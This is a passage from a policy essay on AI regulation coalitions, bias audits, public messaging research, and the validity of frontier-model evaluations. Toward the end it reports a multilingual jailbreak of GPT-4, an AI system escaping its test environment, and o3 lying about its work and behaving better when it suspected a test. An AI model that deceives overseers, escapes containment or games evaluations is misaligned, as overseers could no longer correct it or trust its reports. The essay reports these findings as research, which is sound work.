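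Several critics changed their minds. A release from Lori Trahan's office, *What They're Saying*, quotes Encode's Nathan Calvin calling the new version "meaningfully better", and Leicht thought it worth pursuing. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft because of its preemption clause, now called the bill the best proposal so far, according to another release from Trahan's office, *ICYMI*. *What They're Saying* includes no praise from unions, AI Now or Data & Society. Their absence suggests that the group eager to pass the bill was smaller than the group that had fought the draft, though it doesn't prove that they were opposed, since a sponsor's office collects praise.

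The FRONTIER Act would constrain developers far more than any state law does. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office (2026) says the very largest developers would have to keep a licensed outside assessor with access to unredacted records at any time. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or use inside the company, for 45 days at first and for 90 days after a full written finding.

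The bill has not become law. The House referred it to committee the day it was introduced and has not voted on it. Trahan published a new summary on 19 November, which Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes as a move to "floor preemption". The federal law would then override only state laws that protect people less than it does. The bill will need to be reintroduced in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House.

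The change should please the unions and consumer groups, and may bring some of them back. It also removes much of the bill's appeal to the other side. In July, Obernolte argued that the bill would give developers clear rules and spare the country a patchwork of state laws (Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A floor allows that patchwork to grow. The bill still needs Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature, so it may lose an ally on the right for each one it gains on the left.

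### Europe's late addition

Supporters of joint funding wish the United States had had a head start like the European Union's. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT. The proposal combined product-safety law with the protection of fundamental rights. It banned a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, and set requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing. It hardly mentioned general-purpose models.

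Both fields wanted to change that. The Future of Life Institute began arguing in 2021 that the Act should cover general-purpose systems, and France proposed duties for them in 2022 when it chaired the negotiations among member states. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute published a brief with the same demand, signed by more than fifty people and organisations, including Timnit Gebru. It came out about three weeks after the pause letter, when relations between the fields were at their worst. They were lobbying for much the same thing without speaking to each other, and for different reasons. AI Now's main worry was that developers would use disclaimers to push responsibility onto their customers.

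The European Parliament added duties for these models in June 2023. That November, France reversed itself and joined Germany and Italy in asking for self-regulation. France and Germany each had a young AI company to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The final deal in December kept binding rules. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must test them, reduce any systemic risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents.

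The late addition has since fared better than most of the original bill. The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. The bans on a few practices took effect earlier, in February 2025. The requirements for hiring, credit and other high-risk uses were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. It proposed August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

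Europe's experience therefore gives limited support to the idea that early laws on present harms make it easier to pass later laws on catastrophic risk. Legislators probably saved years by amending an existing bill, but the officials and procedures that now supervise frontier developers did not come from earlier work on biased hiring software. The Commission set up a new AI Office to supervise those developers, and the office was enforcing its part of the Act before national authorities had begun to enforce most of theirs. Existential-risk funders also did not bring about Europe's early start, because European governments wanted to regulate AI for their own reasons.

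### Bias audits that employers didn't publish

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021, is an even more direct test of early law. It was one of the first laws anywhere to require bias audits. An employer that uses software to screen applicants must have an independent auditor check the software every year for differences in its results by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also post a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

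In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these documents. They found 18 audit summaries and 13 notices to applicants. The 373 employers with no posted audit did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and the employer judges whether it does. These employers may use no such software, may have decided that their software doesn't count, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, so the researchers call this null compliance rather than non-compliance.

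The city did little to find out. In a December 2025 audit of the city's enforcement, the New York State Comptroller found that the responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

New York City formally set up the legal definitions, remedies and officials that Casper hoped would later help with more dangerous AI, but very little of this was usable for that purpose in practice. The definition let employers exempt themselves, applicants rarely knew they had grounds to complain, and the officials weren't looking for violations.

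Colorado's attempt got even less far. Its 2024 AI Act required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The state delayed the law, and xAI and the Justice Department sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker law that relies mostly on notices to the people affected. According to Broadband Breakfast, EPIC complained that the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements.

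More money might have helped at some points. A few hundred thousand dollars a year could have paid for a watchdog to file complaints in New York, and lawyers might have persuaded the council to tighten its loose definition. But a donor can't make a city department willing to inspect employers. The New York law's failures were perhaps more useful than the law itself, because anyone drafting rules for frontier audits could learn from them what to avoid. The FRONTIER Act, for example, uses computing power, revenue and spending to define which developers it covers, so a developer can't easily argue that it is exempt. Its drafters could have learned this from New York, though they could also have copied it from SB 53.

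### What the hacking changed

A new AI model, rather than an alliance, may explain Washington's change of direction in 2026. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with hacking abilities well beyond those of earlier systems. Bullock writes that until then the Trump administration had dismissed national security risks from AI, and its AI policy had mainly been to try to preempt state safety laws. On 2 June the president signed an order for the National Security Agency to lead voluntary tests of frontier models' hacking abilities before release. Senior officials even considered a licensing system like the one for new medicines.

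Ten days later the administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model of the same class. Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the model from all public use, and it did not return until July. This was the most severe restriction an American government had yet placed on a frontier developer, and no coalition had asked for it. The government used powers that Congress had designed for other purposes and did not give Anthropic a hearing first.

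The same event moved Congress. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that preempted state laws, and Trahan wrote that Mythos persuaded her to work on one. On the day the FRONTIER Act appeared, Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week. Another co-sponsor, the California Democrat Scott Peters, was one of the eight members of Congress who had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. Two years later he backed a bill that would let the government suspend a model still in development. What he saw the models do in those two years was enough to change his mind without new allies.

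The timing of the laws fits this account. California and New York adopted their transparency laws in 2025, before Mythos, so legislators didn't need a demonstration of hacking to require public documents and incident reports. Illinois passed its audit requirement in May 2026, a month after Mythos, and the emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act came in July. Stronger measures might have followed anyway, since each state was building on the one before, but the jump from reporting duties to a power to suspend models is much larger than the steps between states.

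Even an alert government needs something to enact, and the earlier campaigns helped provide it. Bullock found that parts of the June draft repeated SB 53 almost word for word. SB 53 had come out of the failure of SB 1047, which a mixed alliance had sponsored. According to IAPP's column for privacy professionals, *A view from DC*, the Illinois bill and the president's order had probably both influenced the draft's timing. The draft also adopted and expanded Illinois's idea of independent audits. If nobody had fought for these bills in 2024 and 2025, Congress would have had to start from scratch in 2026 or leave officials to improvise with export controls.

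Bullock's argument about capacity is the best reason to think an earlier alliance could have mattered. An agency takes years to hire technical staff and learn how to write rules that work. Suppose a joint campaign had persuaded Congress in 2023 to give CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, a secure legal basis and $100 million a year. Its staff could have tested Mythos-class models under known rules, and the Commerce Department might have had a better option in June than doing nothing or pulling a product from the market. An agency with that capacity would have reduced risk, and both fields had reason to ask for one.

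But this campaign would have had to win over people who weren't yet worried, including Obernolte, who still supported a moratorium in 2025, and the officials who dismissed the danger that year. More support from AI ethics researchers would have done little to persuade them. Many Democrats were already listening to the safety field in 2023, and most of the votes it lacked were Republican. The allies who persuaded Republicans in 2025 were governors, parents, musicians and evangelicals, and funding research on algorithmic bias would have recruited few of them.

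## Whether present-harm arguments widen support or polarise it

Even if ethics grants had recruited no allies, they could have given safety advocates better arguments. A voter who is not worried about extinction may care a great deal about a cousin who lost a job to software. The danger is that such arguments polarise the issue, so that support for a policy follows party lines. If Republicans associate "algorithmic bias" with Democrats, a bill that mentions it may lose votes that a bill about bioweapons would have kept.

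### Whether one worry displaces the other

Many ethics researchers complain that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments in February, May and June 2024. All were American except 1,500 Britons in May. Some read five news headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across subjects. Depending on the experiment, participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

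The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. Ratings of AI's capacity to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in February and a statistically insignificant 0.12 in June. Only one result hinted that the headlines distracted people from present harms. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The June experiment was larger and found no such drop, so the May result was probably chance.

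Five headlines provide little exposure, and a survey can't show how institutions act when their time is limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open whether extinction narratives affect funding or regulators' attention. Although voters can easily worry about both present harms and extinction, a minister with time for only one AI bill may have to choose between them.

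For joint funding, it would be more useful to know whether reading about biased software makes people want to restrain frontier developers. One group in Hoes and Gilardi's study read only about present harms, but they discuss only the effects of the extinction headlines. They also measured support for AI policies and asked people to sign a petition, but left those results out of the main text.

Friedrich had run a much weaker test in 2023, as a four-week project for a course on AI governance. When he drew students' attention to AI safety, they reported more support for solving ethics problems. Students who worried more about one set of problems also tended to worry more about the other, though general unease about AI could explain that. Neither study gives a donor reason to think that raising public concern about one set of problems reduces concern about the other.

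### Jobs and children, but not inequality

In October 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for AI regulation, tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). The messages covered six themes, with three messages on each: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, so on average they saw each message about three times.

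Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did very well. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. This fits what the foundation already believed, but the method was reasonable and the result was consistent. The main weakness is that the method only ranks messages. The researchers didn't measure opinions before and after, so even the top message might persuade hardly anyone, or the bottom one plenty of people.

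The result for inequality weakens the case for joint funding. None of the six themes was bias or surveillance, and inequality, the theme closest to the traditional concerns of AI ethics, was among the weakest. A donor who chose research for its popular appeal would have funded studies of employment and of children's use of chatbots long before audits of hiring software. Some of those studies count as AI ethics research, but much of that work is economics and child psychology.

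The argument about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Safety advocates may therefore have had an argument for Republicans that didn't need present harms. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) similarly found that conservatives worried more than liberals about China gaining control of chips and using them against the United States, while concern about children was widespread. The argument that AI is dehumanising also scored well, slightly better with liberals.

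A short message also puts an argument that takes an hour to explain at a disadvantage. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. The attendees had chosen to come and were already far more worried than average voters, so they don't represent the public. But legislators and their staff can sit through an hour's briefing, so advocates don't have to rely on short messages to reach them.

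### What legislators click on

The best evidence on legislators comes from an experiment run in late 2021, before ChatGPT, and reported in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*. The political scientists Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. They sent each office one of six messages at random. The message contained a story, expert information or, for the control group, only background on the think tank. It also presented AI as a matter of either economic and international competition or ethics. One of the ethical stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after facial recognition software misidentified him.

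Legislative offices that received expert information were 28% more likely than the control group to engage, which meant clicking a link or signing up for a webinar. Offices that received stories were 34% more likely to engage. Ethical messages did as well as competitive ones, regardless of the legislator's party. Offices were more responsive in states that had not yet legislated on AI and in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions.

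These results suggest that AI's present harms can interest politicians. In 2021, a story about a wrongful arrest drew Republicans' attention about as well as one about competition with China. But the percentages are relative. If three in a hundred control offices had clicked, a 34% increase would mean about four in a hundred. An aide may have done the clicking, and clicking doesn't commit a legislator to a vote. The experiment also had no message about catastrophic risk, so it can't show whether an office that opened a story about facial recognition would later have listened to one about engineered pathogens.

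### How AI bills became partisan

Interest can turn into opposition once there is a bill. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines why some early AI laws split the parties and others didn't. It draws on a survey of state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, and on the debates over laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed between 2019 and 2022. It proposes four triggers for polarisation: how supporters define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who joins the debate, and which area of politics the bill falls into.

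The parties gave similar answers to general questions. Seventy-six per cent of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. But only 129 of the 7,355 legislators answered the survey, about 43 of them Democrats. With so few respondents, the survey could easily have missed a real gap of fifteen points.

A 2019 bill in Idaho shows how the definition of a problem can affect support. Representative Chaney, a Republican, sponsored the bill to regulate software that assesses defendants before trial, the kind Encode would campaign against in California a year later. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased. One opponent denied that there was any such bias, and a defence lawyers' representative called it a theoretical problem. After this dispute nearly defeated the bill, Chaney stressed instead that nobody could see how the software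 weighed each factor. He dropped a requirement to show that the tools were free of bias, and the legislature unanimously passed the rest of the bill, which opened the tools to public inspection.

Illinois began with a mild law in 2019 that required employers to tell applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to analyse video interviews. It passed with support from both parties. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report the race and ethnicity of the people they interviewed and hired. Although the amendment had no enforcement provisions and a Republican spoke in favour of it, a small group of Republicans voted against it. They may have disliked the paperwork or the subject of race, but the amendment introduced both, so it is unclear from the vote which they objected to.

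The survey suggests that the choice of policy tool divides the parties even when race is not involved. Two-thirds of Democrats preferred formal regulation to lighter oversight, compared with 38% of Republicans. Republicans were also 31 percentage points less likely to support building up the government's expertise in AI. Any serious law on frontier models needs that expertise, so it would face the same opposition even if nobody mentioned bias.

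Two Colorado bills show how a bill's advocates affect its support. In 2021, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported a bill on discrimination in insurance pricing. Insurers and chambers of commerce opposed it, no academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. The next year, six academics supported a bill restricting facial recognition, and only two witnesses testified against it. Some Republicans who had opposed the insurance bill voted for this one. In the survey, legislators of both parties ranked academics second among the people they would listen to on AI's ethical implications. This is a reason to fund ethics grants, since a donor can pay for research that makes a witness credible, at least if Republicans don't dismiss the witness because of the donor.

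The facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, which made it harder to treat as another fight about policing. Jacobson and her co-authors call this "subsystem shopping", meaning that advocates look for the area of politics where their bill will cause the least conflict. The choice matters because some uses of AI divide the parties much more than others. Sixty-five per cent of Democrats thought the risks of autonomous weapons outweighed the benefits, compared with 29% of Republicans. The figures were 51% and 18% for police use of AI, and 53% and 48% for personalised recommendations, such as those on social media.

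Each pair of bills differed in several ways at once, so four case studies aren't enough to separate the effects of the triggers. Jacobson and colleagues also looked only at bills that became law, which excludes any that failed because of partisanship. They think agreement has since become harder, as developers have organised their lobbying and vague concerns have turned into demanding rules.

The evidence supports part of each side's case. Arguments about racial bias tended to divide legislators, as critics of joint funding feared. But arguments about privacy and secrecy united them, and ethics researchers work on those subjects too. A politically cautious donor could have funded only work on privacy and secrecy. That would have annoyed the ethics researchers who consider racial bias the central issue, making the grants less useful for building an alliance.

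None of these experiments tested this directly, though doing so would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show voters or legislators a bill on frontier AI testing alone, with rules on bias, or with rules on children's safety, and then compare support for each version by party.

### What survived at the safety institutes

Britain provided a rough test in 2025, when it dropped "safety" from its AI institute's name and took bias out of its work. The institute kept testing frontier models. In July, within six months of the change, it announced the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for technical research on keeping AI systems under control, with Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business among its partners.

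The American evidence is more mixed. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that new instructions to scientists working with the US AI Safety Institute had dropped references to "AI safety", "AI fairness" and "responsible AI", and included a request to reduce "ideological bias". In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. The announcement did not mention loss of control, the danger that existential-risk funders worry about most. The institute continued to test models, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

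Work on severe risks survived in both countries, though in the United States it survived best where officials could call it national security. Nobody can say whether an institute devoted purely to security, founded in 2023, would have kept more staff and a broader remit after the change of government. The removal of the word "safety" suggests that the safety field had a partisan reputation of its own by then.

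### The attacks on effective altruism

That reputation got worse in 2026. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes a campaign by Trump administration officials against the movement. In mid-September the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, called the movement's ideology dangerous. Keeping a narrow agenda for a decade had not protected donors from such attacks.

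The obvious reason is that people associated with effective altruism were among the best-known advocates of regulation and an international slowdown. Trump was trying to avoid regulation and had just rejected a slowdown, so his administration had enough at stake that it would have found something to attack them for.

Some of what the opponents found supports the argument that safety needs a single cause. Critics on social media attacked effective altruists who favour open borders or hold progressive views on gender, and a 2024 survey found that 70% of the movement leans left. But these are members' personal politics, which a grant programme would not have changed. None of the attacks that Forlini describes was about research on algorithmic bias, perhaps because there was so little of it to attack. Cruz had already used the phrase "woke AI" against the moratorium's opponents, and he could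 easily have cited a list of grants to study racial bias as well.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, also accused the movement of trying to "strong arm" the military, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Surveillance and autonomous weapons are old subjects in AI ethics, and weapons had split state legislators more sharply than any other use in the 2021 survey. Ethics grants played no part in drawing Anthropic into this partisan fight. A company that sells AI to the government, or a movement that advises on it, will eventually have to take a position on some present use of it.

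### From worry to a vote

The attacks don't seem to have made the public less worried. A *Politico* poll that Forlini cites found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that they preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered. The institute, which favours regulation, called partisan differences negligible. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a February 2026 survey of 1,741 registered voters, found that they preferred rules even if America might lose its lead. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found only modest differences between left and right on whether government or industry should regulate AI.

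If those results are right, legislators are more divided over AI than their voters, and arguments that reassure Republican voters may do little to persuade Republican politicians. However, Jacobson and her co-authors cite other polling that shows growing partisan gaps.

Voters who worry about AI often have no particular law in mind. In the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, 36% of voters called AI "a big threat" and another 35% called it concerning. Some may be worried about the chatbots their children use, others about warehouse jobs, and others about superintelligence. A legislator could satisfy the first two groups without regulating frontier models.

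Most people also have more pressing worries. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. In a hypothetical district, 70 of every 100 voters might favour testing frontier models, but a legislator would risk losing only the four who would change their vote over AI. If three of those four care mainly about children, an age limit for chatbots would win them back, and the legislator could still side with AI companies against testing.

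Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They hope that anger over a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot could lead to testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also reduce catastrophic risk. They admit that the anger could just as well lead only to parental controls. The better outcome depends on somebody having a stronger bill ready and pushing for it, which safety donors could have paid for directly.

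It is also doubtful that public concern about AI ethics moved Congress. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared 4.9 million public tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 by members of Congress. Congress tended to follow when the public tweeted more about AI in general or its economic side, but not when the public tweeted more about ethics. Yet about 28% of the congressional tweets raised ethical issues, compared with 5% of the public's. Members of Congress must have got that interest elsewhere, quite possibly from researchers, journalists and campaign groups. Work funded by ethics grants might have reached Congress through these groups without first persuading the public, though Congress passed no law on frontier models in those years, and tweeting about an issue doesn't commit a politician to acting on it.

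## Whether ethics research would have improved tests of dangerous AI

Better tests could have lowered catastrophic risk even without persuading voters or legislators. But ethics grants would have improved the tests only if auditors' methods suit the problems that evaluators of frontier models now face, and if evaluators were unlikely to adopt those methods without the grants.

### Gender Shades and the follow-up audit

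In 2017 Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, and Timnit Gebru, who was then at Microsoft Research, tested three commercial products that classify a person's gender from a photograph. At least four-fifths of the faces in the usual test sets had lighter skin, so they assembled a new set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. Their paper, *Gender Shades* (2018), reported that the products' overall accuracy was between 88% and 94%. But when they divided the results by skin type and gender, the error rate was below 1% for lighter-skinned men and between 21% and 35% for darker-skinned women.

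Averages can also be misleading for dangerous models. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach found that GPT-4 complied with about 1% of harmful requests in English. It complied with 79% when they could try each request in several less common languages, such as Zulu.

Deborah Raji, then an engineering student in Toronto, joined Buolamwini to find out what the bad publicity had achieved. *Actionable Auditing* (2019) reports how the same products performed in August 2018, along with products from two companies the first audit hadn't named.

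| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies that did badly in the first audit later released better versions of their systems. The high error rates of Amazon and Kairos, which that audit didn't cover, suggest that the publicity mattered. The comparison is rough, because nobody had measured those two companies' systems in 2017 and they may have been improving too.

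Amazon objected that guessing someone's gender is a different task from identifying them, which is what police use the software for. This was a fair point about what the test measured, but it didn't excuse the errors. In December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms that match faces to identities, and many produced false matches ten to a hundred times as often for Asian and Black faces as for white ones. The two audits had improved gender classification at the companies they named, but face-matching algorithms still made errors that could get someone arrested.

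Naming companies would probably work less well for dangerous capabilities than it did for gender classifiers. A company could fix its gender classifier by training it on more varied photographs, which also improved the product. The knowledge of biology that makes a model dangerous is much of what makes it useful to drug researchers, so a company has a strong reason to keep that knowledge and dispute the test.

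### What a score is evidence of

Amazon's objection was about construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is meant to. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought the idea into research on algorithmic fairness with *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They point out that nobody can directly observe creditworthiness, or a defendant's risk of committing another crime. Someone has to choose an observable stand-in, and people then forget the assumptions behind that choice. Software that predicts reoffending usually learns from arrests. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, its residents will be arrested more often for the same conduct, so the software can predict arrests well and still be wrong about who is likely to commit a crime.

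Jacobs and Wallach divide the problem into several checks. A good measure should cover the whole concept, agree with other measures of the same concept but not with measures of something else, and predict what the concept would lead one to expect. They also ask what happens once people use the measure to make decisions. They treat fairness as a construct like any other, so two teams can both measure it carefully and get opposite answers because they may mean different things by it.

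The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl had already set out this idea in 1955, because personality can't be observed directly either. Jacobs and Wallach showed AI researchers that they had the same problem.

Most people who test language models still don't validate their tests well. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. Only 53.4% of the papers presenting these benchmarks gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. About four-fifths defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Contested definitions were common in benchmarks of alignment, which measure qualities such as "harmlessness". Just 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

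The missing statistics matter if a regulator wants to set a limit. One model might answer 82% of 200 randomly drawn questions correctly and another 80%, but two equally good models would show a gap at least that large more than half the time. A law with a threshold of 81% would restrict the first model and allow the release of the second largely by chance.

Another weakness is that models may have been trained on the test questions. Bean and colleagues cite a well-known set of school maths problems. Models did markedly worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because the old ones were in their training data.

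The review covers papers from leading academic conferences and leaves out tests that companies release without peer review. Many tests of dangerous capabilities are released this way, and they could be better or worse than the ones in the sample. But company staff working to a release date are probably not much more careful about validity than academics writing for reviewers.

### From a biology quiz to a laboratory

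By 2025, leading models were outscoring experts on written tests of biology and laboratory troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested in a real laboratory whether this meant a beginner with such a model could do some of what a trained virologist can.

The study recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The rest had only the internet. The tasks were modelled on the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in, and nobody taught the participants how to do them. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without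 it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

The benchmarks measured how well a model answers an expert's questions, but people read the scores as a measure of how much it helps a beginner. Experts had written the questions in technical language, and an expert knows what to ask and can usually spot a wrong answer. A beginner can't do either reliably. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended wrong materials, and people who used them more did no better at the one task with enough successes to compare. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because it is easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it.

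The trial also does not show that the models were no help. Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to finish. Only nine did, so the result is compatible with AI having cut the completion rate by three-quarters or having more than doubled it. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. There were also signs of a modest benefit. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others. In an analysis that pooled all the tasks, the estimated typical improvement was about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

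The trial also used models from mid-2025, which much stronger ones have since replaced, so it is better evidence about benchmarks than about how dangerous AI is now. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the trial had validity problems too. Real attackers would face a harder task than the trial's because they would have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, but they might also include someone with training.

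AI ethics research deserves little of the credit for exposing the faulty inference. The study took random assignment, a registered plan and assessors who don't know who received the treatment from clinical medicine, and the idea that a test should predict performance outside the test room from psychology. People worried about catastrophe commissioned the study, and they may not have expected its result. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies founded, and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. One of the senior authors works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

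### Starting from real failures

Ethics researchers did tend to think in a way that leads to studies like this one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 research agenda by researchers at Google and elsewhere, illustrated its problems with an imaginary cleaning robot. Raji and Roel Dobbe replied in a 2020 workshop paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, that safety researchers should start from the failures of real systems. They argued that such failures usually involve the people and organisations around a system as well as its design.

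In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the car's software wasn't designed to expect pedestrians outside crossings. But Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, the safety driver was looking at a phone, and the company had no proper safety division. Testing the vision software by itself would have revealed only the first of these faults.

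Safety evaluators have come round to a similar view. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the hacking of Hugging Face as its main example. Apollo, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, says outsiders usually got to examine a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Such testing couldn't have caught the behaviour behind the intrusion, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where it uses a model. Raji and Dobbe made more or less the same argument six years earlier, but it became persuasive only after a real failure.

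A record of failures helps only with the kinds of failure that have already happened, and accident investigators cannot study a loss of control before the first one occurs.

### When the tasks run out

Auditors of hiring software know what a bad result looks like from the applicants it has rejected, but evaluators of frontier models are often looking for an ability that no system has shown before.

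METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Evaluators have to keep building longer tasks as AI models improve. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) says that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. As models outgrew those tasks, METR's estimates became very uncertain. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that it put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. New tasks are also expensive. If METR wrote forty 40-hour tasks and paid three experts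 to attempt each one, it would need 4,800 hours of skilled work before it tested a single model. Fairness research would not have reduced that work.

Ideas about validity do help in interpreting METR's time horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for the systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Equal steps on METR's chart can therefore represent very different amounts of progress. Fithian provides diagnostic plots for checking the measure's construct validity and recommends reading the time horizons alongside them.

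It is also unclear how well time horizons carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths implied by benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios don't mean much, because Naam inferred the benchmark lengths from a different index of model ability, and the companies' tasks may be harder for reasons unrelated to length. But a gap of that size would be the same problem as in the biology trial, in a different line of work.

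METR has started to include tasks with no checkable answer. In one, models had to design new evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Scores on such tasks depend on who is judging. Ethics researchers are familiar with this problem because people from different backgrounds often disagree about whether a sentence is offensive. Bean and colleagues recommend describing the raters and reporting how much they differ, advice METR could apply directly.

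### When the model can tell

Current language models may behave differently when they are being tested, unlike a product that guesses gender from photographs, which gives the same answer whether or not an auditor sent the photograph. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as lying about its work or secretly breaking a rule. The rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often described the situation as a probable test, and further experiments showed that the model behaved better when its reasoning did so. Some of the improvement would therefore probably disappear in ordinary use.

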